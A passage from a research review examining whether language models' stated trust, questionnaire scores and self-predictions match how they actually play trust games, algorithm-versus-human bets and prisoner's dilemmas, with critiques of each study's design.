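The rerun tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama 4. The ratings no longer showed a large gap in favour of human experts. Only GPT-5's average gap differed significantly from zero, and it favoured the algorithm (p = .04).

Yet all six models rated the algorithm above the human significantly more often than the reverse. The average gap can be near zero if a model usually rates the algorithm slightly higher but sometimes rates it much lower. For example, if the algorithm scores 5 points higher on 18 tasks and 10 points lower on the other nine, it scores higher on two-thirds of the tasks, but the average gap is zero. The newer models still tended to prefer human experts on subjective tasks.

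The bets also changed, with the newer models nearly always backing the better record, even when it was the human's (see table). They may still lean towards the algorithm, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). The test had also become too easy to measure a lean well, because the newer models made too few mistakes to show whether those mistakes favoured the algorithm. Records of 70 and 60 per cent would be harder to tell apart, so the "human" or "algorithm" label could have more influence on the bets.

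The 2024 reversal, in which models claimed to trust humans more but bet on algorithms, did not persist in newer models. If anything, the newer models favour the algorithm more often in their ratings than in their bets.

Bo and colleagues suggest that the ratings changed because newer training text is more favourable to AI, because the models reason better, or both, but they did not test either explanation. There is separate evidence that recent models favour AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, had 11 models estimate salaries and found that changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10 per cent. However, a model could favour AI as a field without trusting an algorithm over a doctor.

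### Whether the ratings and bets conflict

Even in 2024, the models could have trusted experts in general and bet on a particular algorithm without contradicting themselves, because they saw twenty past predictions when betting but no performance data when rating their trust. Someone who trusts doctors more than apps would be sensible to bet on an app after seeing that it had been right nine times out of ten and the doctor only five.

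Bo and colleagues divide how often a model rated the human higher by how often it bet on the human, and treat any ratio other than 1 as a mismatch. In 2024 the ratio ranged from 1.29 to 8.52. This measure does not account for the fact that models saw records when they bet but not when they gave ratings. Suppose a model rates the human higher in 80 per cent of comparisons and then makes every bet correctly, which means betting on the human 50 per cent of the time. Its ratio is 1.6, although it has done nothing inconsistent. The same problem affects the 2026 result. Because the newer models' bets mostly followed the records, ratios below 1 mainly show that their ratings favoured the algorithm when they had no records.

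The trials in which the human had the better record are much stronger evidence of bias. The smaller 2024 models bet on the algorithm in about two-thirds of these trials, even though the extra information favoured the human, as the models' ratings had. This finding doesn't depend on the ratings, because the two kinds of trial differed only in which source had the good record. A model that used only the records would have been equally accurate in both.

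If a model starts with no view about either source and sees nine correct predictions out of ten from one and five from the other, the chance that the first is more accurate is about 97 per cent. The small sample is therefore a weak defence of the models. A strong prior belief that algorithms predict better could outweigh that evidence, and it would have some basis. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by about 10 per cent on average. But most of the 2024 models had rated the human expert as more trustworthy. If they also believed that algorithms predict better, their ratings did not reflect that belief, perhaps because trusting a cardiologist involves more than expecting accurate predictions.

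If the smaller models couldn't count the correct predictions, that would explain why the label could affect the bets so much, but not why the errors favoured the algorithm. A model that can't read the records and has no bias should guess evenly, as Llama 3.1 8B roughly did. The lean towards the algorithm appeared in most models across all six tasks, which makes it a better candidate for a disposition than the ratings, at least in those models.

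### What a matched design would need

Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they followed two earlier human experiments instead of writing directly comparable prompts. Their experiments fill only two of the four cells that a matched comparison requires:

| | No past predictions shown | Past predictions shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust rating** | Tested | Not tested |
| **Bet** | Not tested | Tested |

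Ratings and bets should agree within each column if the records explain why they differed, but not if the form of the question does. The original human experiments came closer to this design. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the person's record, the model's, both or neither, then had every group make the same choice and rate their confidence.

A matched version for language models would also need to present one task at a time, describe both sources as equally specialised, frame both the rating and the bet in terms of accuracy, and collect them in separate conversations. Some trials should give both sources identical records, so that a consistent preference must come from the label, however well the model counts.

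Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, measured behaviour without any track record, which gives an idea of what the missing cells might contain. They told four models how other people or other language models had supposedly answered a yes-or-no question. When nine sources gave the same wrong answer to a reading question, the models gave that answer 36.5 per cent of the time if the sources were described as experts and 16.0 per cent if they were described as language models. Friends had no more influence than language models, so the models were deferring to expertise rather than to humans in general. Without track records, behaviour therefore favoured human experts, as the 2024 ratings did. This suggests that the records explain part of the 2024 difference, although the 2024 models were different and results for language models as sources may not apply to other algorithms.

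In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) measured GPT-4's stated trust in a human and an algorithm, and how much each influenced its forecasts. GPT-4 saw both sources' errors from the previous round and their new predictions, made its own forecast, and then scored its trust in each source. The researchers calculated each source's weight from how close GPT-4's forecast was to that source's prediction. For example, if the human predicts 40, the algorithm predicts 60 and GPT-4 forecasts 55, the human's weight is 25 per cent.

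Larger past errors lowered both the weight and the trust score. When both sources had large errors, labeling a source as human rather than leaving it unidentified lowered its weight by 1.5 points but did not significantly change its trust score. Feng and colleagues conclude that the trust scores are a poor guide to what GPT-4 relies on. But trust fell by an estimated 1.0 point, with a margin of error that included 1.5, and when errors were small the human label significantly lowered both measures. When the same information was available for both measures, stated trust and reliance were fairly similar in this one model.

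How a question is asked can still matter when models are given the same information. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which news outlets, journals and online shops they considered better. They also had the models choose between items with equivalent content but different source names. Neither task included a track record, but how closely the models' choices matched their stated preferences varied widely. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 Mini favoured news sources with fewer followers, but it favoured sources with more followers when choosing between stories.

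*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) is the most careful test of how a source's label affects current models. It gave models the same two-sentence argument against an answer and changed only the description of the AI assistant that supplied it. Calling the assistant a specialist made three older models go against their original answer 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often. Across four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the increase was 2.0 points. Both sources were AI assistants, so the test doesn't compare trust in humans with trust in algorithms. The same method would work for that comparison, though, and it can detect effects far smaller than the ones Bo and colleagues found in 2024.

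## How models play the trust game, and whether they predict their own play

If the trust game measures a model's behavior unreliably, the game's results correlate less with any questionnaire, so it matters how much the amount the model sends changes with the character it plays and the story around the game.

### Characters who send money

Several later experiments build on *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In that study, GPT-4 wrote 53 characters, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and other models then played each character as the trustor, who could send up to $10. As usual in the trust game, the amount sent was tripled. Before deciding, the model wrote out the character's beliefs, desires and intentions. One character, a lawyer who believed in calculated risks, sent $5.

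Xie and colleagues concluded that models' trust behaviour resembles people's, and that GPT-4's is particularly close. The averages in an early version of their paper, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behaviors?*, only partly support this. GPT-4's characters sent $6.90 on average, and people sent about $6.00. In a dictator game with the same tripling, GPT-4's characters still gave $6.30, while people gave $3.60. The chance of repayment therefore added $2.40 to what people sent and only 60 cents to what GPT-4 sent. GPT-4 came close to the human amount mostly through generosity, which accounts for a much smaller share of what people send.

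The averages also differed between models, from $3.50 for one version of GPT-3.5 to $7.40 for Vicuna 7B, a small open model. These two models sent the same average amount in both games, with or without a chance of repayment. As with other results from persona prompts, these amounts are weak evidence of how a model plays without an assigned character.

### Selfish and unselfish players

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) also had models play without a character, then as a selfish player and as an unselfish one. They used the public chat websites of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (since renamed Gemini) between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players started with 12 points, and the trustor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12. For comparison, the researchers used 82 women from an earlier laboratory experiment and classed some of them as selfish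 or unselfish based on how much they gave in a dictator game.

The table shows the average share of points that trustors sent in a single round.

| Player | No character | Selfish | Unselfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | About half | 23% | 73% |
| Claude | About half | 20% | 87% |
| Bard | About half | 49% | 66% |
| People | About half | About 49% | About 66% |

When the models played the trustee without an assigned character, they returned 23 to 32 per cent of everything they held, compared with 17 per cent for people. When playing a selfish character, Claude returned nothing, ChatGPT-4 returned 7 per cent and Bard returned 17 per cent. When playing an unselfish character, the three returned 37 to 50 per cent.

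Across all the games, changing the character moved the amounts sent and returned 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the model did. Changing the game affected the amount sent even less and had almost no effect on the amount returned. The effect of character is weaker evidence against a disposition than its size suggests, because the prompt told the models to be selfish or unselfish. A person who agreed to play a selfish character would also send less without losing their own disposition.

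The results without a character are better evidence, but they are mixed. In a single round, all three models sent about half, and each varied only half as much as people did. But human trustors typically send half, so the models may simply have given the textbook answer. As trustee, ChatGPT-4 returned about a third of its points in a single round and 51 per cent in the first round of a six-round game. Claude and Bard returned more than people in the single round but less in the six-round game.

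Ou and colleagues also checked whether players responded to their partners. When a human trustee returned a share 10 percentage points larger, the trustor sent about 14 points more in the next round. ChatGPT-4 and Bard hardly reacted, and Claude sent about 2 points less. The researchers conclude that the models' occasional reactions were probably random. That describes ChatGPT-4 and Bard reasonably well when they played without a character, but Claude's reactions were fairly consistent. It tended to send less after a larger return in both kinds of repeated game and as all three kinds of player, and four of those six relations were statistically significant.

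The set-up may explain why the models reacted so little. In each request, a model played 30 single-round games or five repeated ones against itself, apparently writing both players' moves, so it had no separate partner to respond to. Games in the same reply were also not independent, so the several hundred games per condition contain less information than the same number of independent games would.

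### The same game in different words

In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) varied the story instead of using personality descriptions. They prepared 40 alternative versions of each of seven economic tasks, keeping the rules and possible payoffs the same. The basic trust game has an anonymous partner. In one alternative, a business partner wants money for a joint marketing campaign, and in another, a business partner wants money for a new branch.

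For each model, the researchers fitted a formula to some of the versions to predict the amount sent from the starting sum and the multiplier. They then compared its predictions for a new version with those of a formula fitted to that version alone. Their score runs from 0, where the two formulas are interchangeable, to 1. Averaged over four models, it was 0.525 for both the trust game and the dictator game, 0.464 for the public goods game, and 0.052 for a choice between two lotteries. Models' play was therefore less stable in the games that researchers use to measure trust and generosity than in the lottery choice.

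The score of 0.525 makes the instability look larger than it was in money terms, because it measures how often the two formulas' predictions fall into different bands, not how far apart they are. By a second measure, a formula taken from other versions of the trust game had a typical prediction error only about 3 per cent larger than a formula fitted to the version being predicted. The stories changed how much models sent, but choices within a single story also varied considerably.

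Some of the change may be reasonable, because a disposition to trust need not produce the same transfer in every relationship. Under identical rules, a person might well send more towards a new branch than towards a marketing campaign, or trust a business partner more than a stranger.

Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered had no consistent effect on their trust-game scores. It lowered scores by 8 per cent on average, but Llama 3.1 70B's score fell by 20 per cent and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's rose by 38 per cent. All four models tested, which also included GPT-4.1 nano and Gemma 3 12B, are weak by current standards. A stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, was among the most stable in three of the other tasks, but the researchers did not test it on the trust game.

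### What models expect a trustee to return

In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) separated a model's expectation about what share of the money trustees return from the other motives behind a transfer. They call this expectation a trustworthiness prior when the model has no evidence yet about particular trustees.

Their method works like a game of telephone, in which a message drifts towards whatever the players find most natural. One cycle goes as follows:

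1. The researchers choose a starting share, for example 20 per cent.
2. A program simulates five games in which trustors send $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. The amounts triple to $75 in total, and the program returns each of those dollars with a probability of 20 per cent, so about $15 comes back.
3. The model sees the five results and predicts what share a trustee would return in a new game.
4. If the model answers 23 per cent, the program simulates five new games with that share, and the next cycle begins.

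The model sees only the latest five games each time, so evidence about the starting share fades while the model's own expectations affect every cycle. In the researchers' formula, those expectations count as α imaginary dollars that trustees have already returned and β that they have kept. After seeing *y* dollars returned out of 75, the model's best estimate is

(α + *y*) / (α + β + 75)

Suppose α is 6.3 and β is 10.7, so the model's initial estimate of the return is 37 per cent. After seeing $15 returned, its estimate is 21.3/92, or 23 per cent. Each cycle closes a little under a fifth of the remaining gap to 37 per cent, so less than 2 per cent of the original gap is left after 20 cycles. A chain that starts at 90 per cent also ends up near 37 per cent.

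Yan and colleagues ran 270 chains for each of 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026, with starting shares from 10 to 90 per cent. The models included members of the GPT-4 and GPT-5 families, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and several open models. The chains typically settled within 20 cycles. The researchers compared the results with a review of human trust games, which found that trustees return 37.2 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points. GPT-4.1 came closest to this distribution, with a divergence of 0.13 (0 means identical). GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted smaller returns than people make.

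The method provides a range of expectations rather than the one amount a single game provides. This matters for models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, whose estimates clustered around two separate values, because a single average would describe neither cluster. The width of the range is less certain than its centre, however. The proof that such chains recover a prior assumes that each answer is a random draw from the model's updated beliefs. If the model gives its best estimate instead, the chain settles around the right average but with too little spread. In the example above, the standard deviation would be about 8 points instead of 11.

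A larger difficulty is that the prompt asks the model to imagine it is a behavioural economist predicting what a participant in an experiment will do, so its answers describe the participant's behaviour rather than its own. GPT-4.1 may match people so well because its training text includes the results of many such experiments. If so, it could predict human trustees well whatever its own level of trust or trustworthiness.

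Yan and colleagues checked whether the prior predicts GPT-4.1's own behaviour. They showed it one earlier game, had it play trustee, and used three different priors to try to predict the share it returned.

| Prior used in the prediction | Typical error | Correlation with GPT-4.1's returns |
|---|---|---|
| Every share equally likely | 0.161 | 0.79 |
| Human distribution | 0.127 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1's own prior | 0.119 | 0.82 |

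GPT-4.1's own prior predicted its returns best, but the human distribution did almost as well. Even a prior with every share equally likely gave a correlation of 0.79, because the prediction also used the earlier game shown in the prompt. Most of what could be predicted about GPT-4.1's returns therefore came from that example, as the prompt account would suggest.

The prior also changed with the description of the trustor. Across public figures and occupations, GPT-4.1's average expected return ranged from 29.8 to 44.7 per cent. In a separate test, its expected return was about 18 per cent when the trustor was neither warm nor competent, 20 per cent when only competent, 35 per cent when only warm, and 45 per cent when both. These effects are regular, but they mean that the prior depends on the partner as well as the model. Yan and colleagues list the assumption that the prior is stable across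 interactions as a limitation.

### Predicting how characters will play

None of these experiments asked a model to predict its own play and then compared the prediction with how it played. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for characters that models role-played. The study asked Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B how attributes such as age, education and political views affect trust or the amount sent. Each model then played the trustor as 50 characters, each of whom had $10.

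The first of the two consistency measures is the rank correlation between the order of a model's predictions for different groups and the order of the average amounts that the characters actually sent. In one sample answer about political views, a model predicted that extremely liberal people would send $6.50 on average, slightly liberal people $5.50, slightly conservative people $4.50 and extremely conservative people $3.50.

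The second measure compares effect sizes, where an effect size is the share of the total variation in transfers that comes from differences between the groups. In the sample answer, the variance between the four averages is 1.25 and the variance within the groups averages about 4.1, so the predicted effect size is 1.25/(1.25 + 4.1), or 0.23. The researchers calculate the same figure from the characters' play and take the difference between the two.

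When asked for dollar amounts, Llama 3.1 70B correctly ranked the four political groups by how much they would send (a rank correlation of 1.00), but it was quite wrong about how much politics affected the amount. Its effect size was off by 0.21, as would happen if it expected politics to account for 23 per cent of the variation and the true figure were 2 per cent.

The next table gives the medians over nine attributes. Each cell shows the rank correlation (higher is better), followed by the difference in effect size (lower is better).

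| Question put to the model | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trusts more? (game not described) | 0.80 / 0.02 | 0.49 / 0.01 | 0.80 / 0.09 |
| Who trusts more? (game described) | 0.40 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.01 | 0.40 / 0.09 |
| How many dollars will each group send? | 0.83 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.21 |

Describing the game did not help, and the rank correlation halved in two of the models. Mannekote and colleagues conclude that asking about dollars improves the rankings but exaggerates the effects. The medians show the exaggeration in all three models, but the better rankings only in Gemma. The exaggeration was greatest for personality. All three models correctly predicted that characters more open to experience would send more, but their effect sizes were off by 0.54 to 0.56.

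These figures are coarse. Citizenship has only two values in the data, so its rank correlation can only be 1 or −1, and a random guess would get a perfect score half the time. With 50 characters in four groups, chance alone produces an effect size of about 0.06, larger than several of the differences in the table. The medians also change with the stakes. When the researchers raised the starting sum from $10 to $100, Gemma's average rank correlation fell from 0.50 to −0.14, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from around 0.5 to more than 0.8.

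Mannekote and colleagues then added beliefs to the game prompt. When they gave each model its own earlier beliefs, the rank correlation between those beliefs and the characters' play rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 0.40 to almost zero in Gemma. They also gave the models altered beliefs. Even when the altered order still correlated 0.80 with the original, its correlation with the characters' play was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 70B, −0.14 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.08 in Gemma. With larger alterations, the correlations were 0.20, 0.40 and 0.14, respectively.

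If the Llama models had simply acted on whatever beliefs the prompt contained, the altered beliefs should have guided their play as well as their own beliefs did. They did not, which suggests that the models' play also depends on associations from training that a few lines of text do not override. This is evidence against the simplest version of the prompt account, but it is weak because the correlations are rough.

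In the last experiment, a model forecast how much it would send, playing as one character, in each of six rounds against a partner who followed a fixed rule and returned at most $1, $3 or $5. The average error grew almost steadily from the first round to the sixth in most combinations of model and partner. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 8B's forecasts for the $3 and $5 partners, where the error stayed level or fell slightly.

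Poor reasoning about the game may explain part of the mismatch between forecasts and play. In one sample forecast against the $5 partner, the character sends nothing in four of the six rounds, although sending $2 would bring back $5 every time. The explanation for the fourth round describes the partner as consistently returning $5, then adds that no money has come back yet. A model that cannot work out the best move may forecast one move and play another, even if its idea of the character stays the same.

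### Predictions without characters

A wrong prediction about how retired or conservative people play is a mistake about other people, not a false self-report. The published results also leave out agreeableness, because the researchers used it only while preparing the prompts. The three models are small or old, and Mannekote and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may be more consistent. Their study is therefore good evidence that weaker models apply their stated beliefs unevenly in role-play, but only indirect evidence about whether a model can describe its own trust.

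The closest equivalent to a self-report is a question about the model's own next choice. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) includes several such questions. In one, the model reads descriptions of two situations and says in which it would be more likely to take a certain action, considering how it would actually behave. In another, it sees the exact test item and predicts its own result. The paper concludes, in its subtitle, that what language models say about themselves is generic. A researcher could use the same wording for a trust game by asking the model how much it will send, then letting it play in a separate conversation.

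The trust-game experiments in *Social Priors* are close to this design because the fine-tuned models were not given a character to play. The training documents described users of AI assistants as either helpful or exploitative towards others. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers measured its answers to a six-item trust questionnaire, the return it predicted if it sent all $10, and the amount it sent. The model predicted the return and chose the amount in separate calls.

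The Qwen version trained on exploitative users had a lower questionnaire score than the other trained version, and its forecasts and transfers were also lower. But although it reported low trust, it sent more to strangers than the original model did. OLMo's transfers fell after the same training, so the mismatch may be specific to Qwen.

Forecasts also failed to match transfers when the partner was an AI-assistant user with a record of ten generous exchanges. Both versions of Qwen predicted a return of about $15 if they sent $10, but one sent $8.60 and the other $3.70. The less trusting version sent $7.30 to an ordinary person with the same record. Its forecast therefore did not reflect its caution towards AI-assistant users, whom its training documents had described as exploitative. The mismatch is not a strict contradiction, because the forecast question covered only the full $10 and two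 players who expect the same average return may accept different levels of risk.

However, a general dislike of risk cannot explain the rest of its play. After ten exchanges in which a person had returned very little, the less trusting version sent that person $0.08 on average. It sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return. OLMo showed a smaller difference in the same direction, sending $1.50 to the person and $3.50 to the device. A researcher who looked only at the average amount sent, or only at the expected return, would have missed this tendency to distrust people in particular.

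## Agreeableness scores and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Few of the trust-game experiments gave a model both a questionnaire about itself and a game to play without an assigned character. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, did both with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, using the prisoner's dilemma. They then told each model its own personality scores and had it play again, and all three models cooperated more. If a high agreeableness score described a cooperative tendency the model already had, telling the model its score should hardly have changed its play.

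### Similar scores, different play

Each model filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire 20 times. Agreeableness averaged 4.24 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 4.27 for both GPT-4o and GPT-5, compared with 3.66 for people, a gap of about 0.8 human standard deviations. Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning had little effect on the averages.

The models then played ten-round games with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, and they knew the number of rounds. Each model played 100 games against each of five simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. Tit-for-tat cooperated first and then copied the model's previous move. Grim trigger cooperated until the model defected once, then defected for the rest of the game.

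The models' agreeableness scores differed by only 0.03, less than the run-to-run noise, so they cannot explain why the models played differently. GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated fairly often even with the opponents that always defected or chose at random, and GPT-4o was more cautious with both. GPT-5 cooperated much less than GPT-4o with the random opponent. It also cooperated less with the other three opponents, often defecting in the last round, when they could no longer retaliate.

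Cooperation can also change sharply between generations of one company's models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 per cent in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. If these models had scored alike on a questionnaire, their scores would not have predicted either change.

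### When a model reads its own scores

Before the second set of games, each model read a profile listing its five scores, with a sentence about each. In the prompts in the preprint by Sakai and colleagues, any agreeableness score between 3.5 and 4.5 produced the same sentence, which called the model "generally cooperative and trusting".

The published paper plots the cooperation rates for each opponent and reports statistical tests of the changes. The table uses those tests to express each rise in cooperation in standard deviations between games. A dash means the paper reports no significant change.

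| Opponent | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | – | – | 0.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | – | – | 0.8 |
| Grim trigger | – | – | 0.7 |
| Random | 1.1 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Always defects | 1.8 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

GPT-4o's figures are so large partly because its games against any one opponent varied very little. In percentage terms, its cooperation rose more against the random opponent than against the one that always defected.

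The dashes are not evidence that the scores were accurate. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o already cooperated at high rates with the first three opponents, so the profile could raise those rates only slightly. GPT-5's rate could rise more because it had been defecting in the last round. After it read its profile, its cooperation with these opponents approached 100 per cent, so those defections must have become rare.

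The extra cooperation could lower a model's payoff, since cooperating with an opponent that always defects earns 0 points, while defecting earns 1. Total payoffs fell for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o.

The opponent still mattered far more than the profile. Calculations from the same tests show that differences between opponents accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in GPT-3.5-turbo's cooperation, 86 per cent in GPT-4o's and 79 per cent in GPT-5's. The profile accounted for about 10, 11 and 3 per cent, even including its interaction with the opponent. Opponents this extreme would make any player's behaviour vary a good deal, but the models clearly adjusted their cooperation to the opponent they faced.

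The rise in cooperation counts against the simplest version of the disposition account, in which the score describes everything that matters about how the model plays. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, because a fairly generous person might also give more after being described as generous and asked to act accordingly.

The profile also described the model as "cooperative" before a game in which one of the moves was called "Cooperate". Such wording can have a large effect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that neutral labels removed Llama-3-8B's tendency to cooperate. The profile also instructed the model to consider its traits when making decisions and to choose in a way that felt authentic to them. A model could reasonably interpret this as an instruction to play a cooperative character.

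The experiment also did not test whether the scores were accurate. A model with the average human score of 3.66 would have received the same sentence about agreeableness. A better control would be to give some models a false profile and check whether it changed their play more than a true profile did.

### Extreme scores

In the last experiment, Sakai and colleagues used false profiles, setting one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and leaving the other four at their measured values. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent, not even the one that always cooperated, and GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated less with all five opponents. With agreeableness at 5, GPT-4o cooperated more with the random opponent and the one that always defected, and it had its lowest average payoff of any profile. GPT-5 also became more cooperative, but its cooperation with those two opponents rose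 less than GPT-4o's.

Agreeableness had a larger effect than any other trait in all three models. The wording made this very likely, because only the agreeableness sentences mentioned cooperation, competition or self-interest. At a score of 1, they described the model as "highly competitive and skeptical" and as putting self-interest first, whereas the sentence for low openness described only a preference for familiar approaches.

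Sakai and colleagues argue that prompt compliance cannot fully explain their results, because a model that simply matched high agreeableness with cooperation would cooperate with everyone, and these models adjusted to their opponents. The adjustment shows that the models combined the profile with the record of play. But a model following an instruction to play a cooperative character would also adjust, since even a cooperative character may stop helping a partner who never helps back. And at the lowest agreeableness score, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did respond uniformly, defecting against every opponent.

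The experiment is good evidence that a model can act on a description of its agreeableness. Like other results from persona prompts, though, it is weak evidence of how the model plays without such a description. To test whether unprompted scores predict play, researchers would need to compare how models with different scores play when the prompt contains no profile.

Researchers can also change a trait by altering a model's internal activity, without describing the trait to the model. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) reports that raising agreeableness this way made models easier to exploit, and that they lied less when they could communicate before acting. Compliance is a less likely explanation here because the models had no personality profile to follow. However, these experiments also show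 the effect of changing a trait, not whether an unaltered model's score predicts its behaviour.

### Fixed and changing partners

A model with a cooperative disposition should cooperate without being given a profile and with more than one kind of partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) had five small open models play 100 rounds, either with the same partner throughout or after being told that the partner would change. The prompt did not include the game's name and used "Blue" for cooperation and "Yellow" for defection.

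In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners were shuffled. The difference makes sense because only a returning partner can repay cooperation or punish defection. The models showed a much smaller difference, or the opposite one. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Falcon 7B stayed above 87 per cent in both. Gemma 7B's rate fell only from 93 per cent with a fixed partner to 88 per cent with changing ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini both cooperated more with changing partners, and Phi Mini's rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

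Some of this apparent cooperation may be a preference for the first option, because the prompt always listed Blue first. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) left Falcon 7B and several other small models out of their main experiments because these models chose the first option more than 95 per cent of the time, whatever it was. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a preference for the letter A that persisted when A was no longer listed first, so researchers need to vary both the order and the labels to detect such biases.

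Gao and Raffo apparently ran each condition only once per model. Since each round can affect the next, a few early defections could have affected the rest of Phi's game, so its 22-point rise may be due to chance. The prompt also told the models that they were human decision-makers, so the results may partly reflect how they portray a person.

Qwen cooperated in every round and scored 300 points in each condition, so its partner must also have cooperated in all 100 rounds. Since Qwen never faced a defection, its record doesn't show how it would respond to one. Unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and grim trigger would all have produced the same result.

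### Partners described as copies

A partner's identity can matter even to a selfish player. If the partner is a copy that will probably make the same choice, cooperating makes mutual cooperation more likely. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested how models respond to a stated percentage of similarity. With high reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply from defecting to cooperating at about 50 per cent, which matches the paper's payoff calculation. But models cooperated less when the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference.

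*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a public goods game to test whether a model behaves differently when told it is playing itself. Two players received 10 points in each of 20 rounds, and the common pot was multiplied by 1.6 and split evenly, so each point contributed lowered the contributor's own payoff by 0.2 points and raised the pair's total by 0.6.

GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. Each player's prompt described its partner either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, as the same model as the player. The prompt also set a goal of prioritising either collective welfare or the player's own payoff, or set no goal.

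The table shows how many more points, on average, a model contributed per round when told it was playing itself. In each cell, the first figure is from the original experiment, and the second is from a repeat that reworded the prompts and left out both the reminder of the partner's name each round and the request for reasoning.

| Model | Both told to be collective | Neither given a goal | Both told to be selfish |
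|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 / −0.5 | 0.5 / 0.3 | 3.0 / 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 / −0.3 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 3.3 / 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 / 0.4 | 0.2 / −0.2 | 2.0 / −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 / −0.1 | 0.1 / −0.4 | 2.6 / −0.6 |

The middle column is the most relevant to a model's own disposition. In that column, the partner's identity changed contributions by about half a point at most. In the original experiment, it changed contributions more when models had a goal. Models told to be collective gave less, and those told to be selfish gave more. Long and Teplica suspect that the models were considering their partner's similar reasoning abilities.

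The goal's position in the prompt may also explain the results. Prompts that called the partner "another AI agent" opened with the goal, while prompts that named the model put the goal after the name. If the later position weakened the goal's influence, collective players would give less, selfish players would give more, and players without a goal would hardly change. Position can't be the whole explanation, because the repeat kept this difference in order and found much smaller effects.

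In a third experiment, each model actually played three copies of itself. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to be collective, contributed up to 2.5 points more when told that the other players were its copies. In the two-player games, it had contributed less when told it was playing itself. The effect of the partner's identity therefore depends on details that should not change a stable preference for one's own copies.

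### Disposition or failure to respond

A model that cooperates steadily may have a tendency to cooperate that is strong enough to outweigh changes in the partner or the payoffs, or it may repeat the same answer without taking those changes into account. Both produce the same cooperation rate. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models cooperated at high rates that hardly changed with the reward for cooperating or the chance of another round. This result fits either explanation.

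Swapping the payoffs of Blue and Yellow in Gao and Raffo's game would help to distinguish a disposition to cooperate from a habit of answering Blue. After the swap, a model disposed to cooperate should switch to Yellow, while one with the habit would still answer Blue. The swap also reveals a preference for either label.

A model may also predict its partner's moves without adapting to them. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game in which both players do best by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. When the partner alternated between the two options, GPT-4 kept choosing the one it preferred, although it could predict the partner's moves correctly from the fifth round. When the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing, it began to alternate too.

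In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 began by cooperating, but after a single defection it never cooperated again, even if its partner cooperated in every later round. This pattern held across changes to the order and labels of the options, the cover story and the currency. Mutual cooperation exceeded 10 per cent in only two versions, both of which used coins. The pattern held up better under rewording than most of the behaviour in trust games. Yet GPT-4 started cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes. Its behaviour did not change as the last round approached, or with the probability that the game would continue. An average cooperation rate would be a poor measure of this conditional tendency, because it would depend mostly on how often GPT-4's partners defected.

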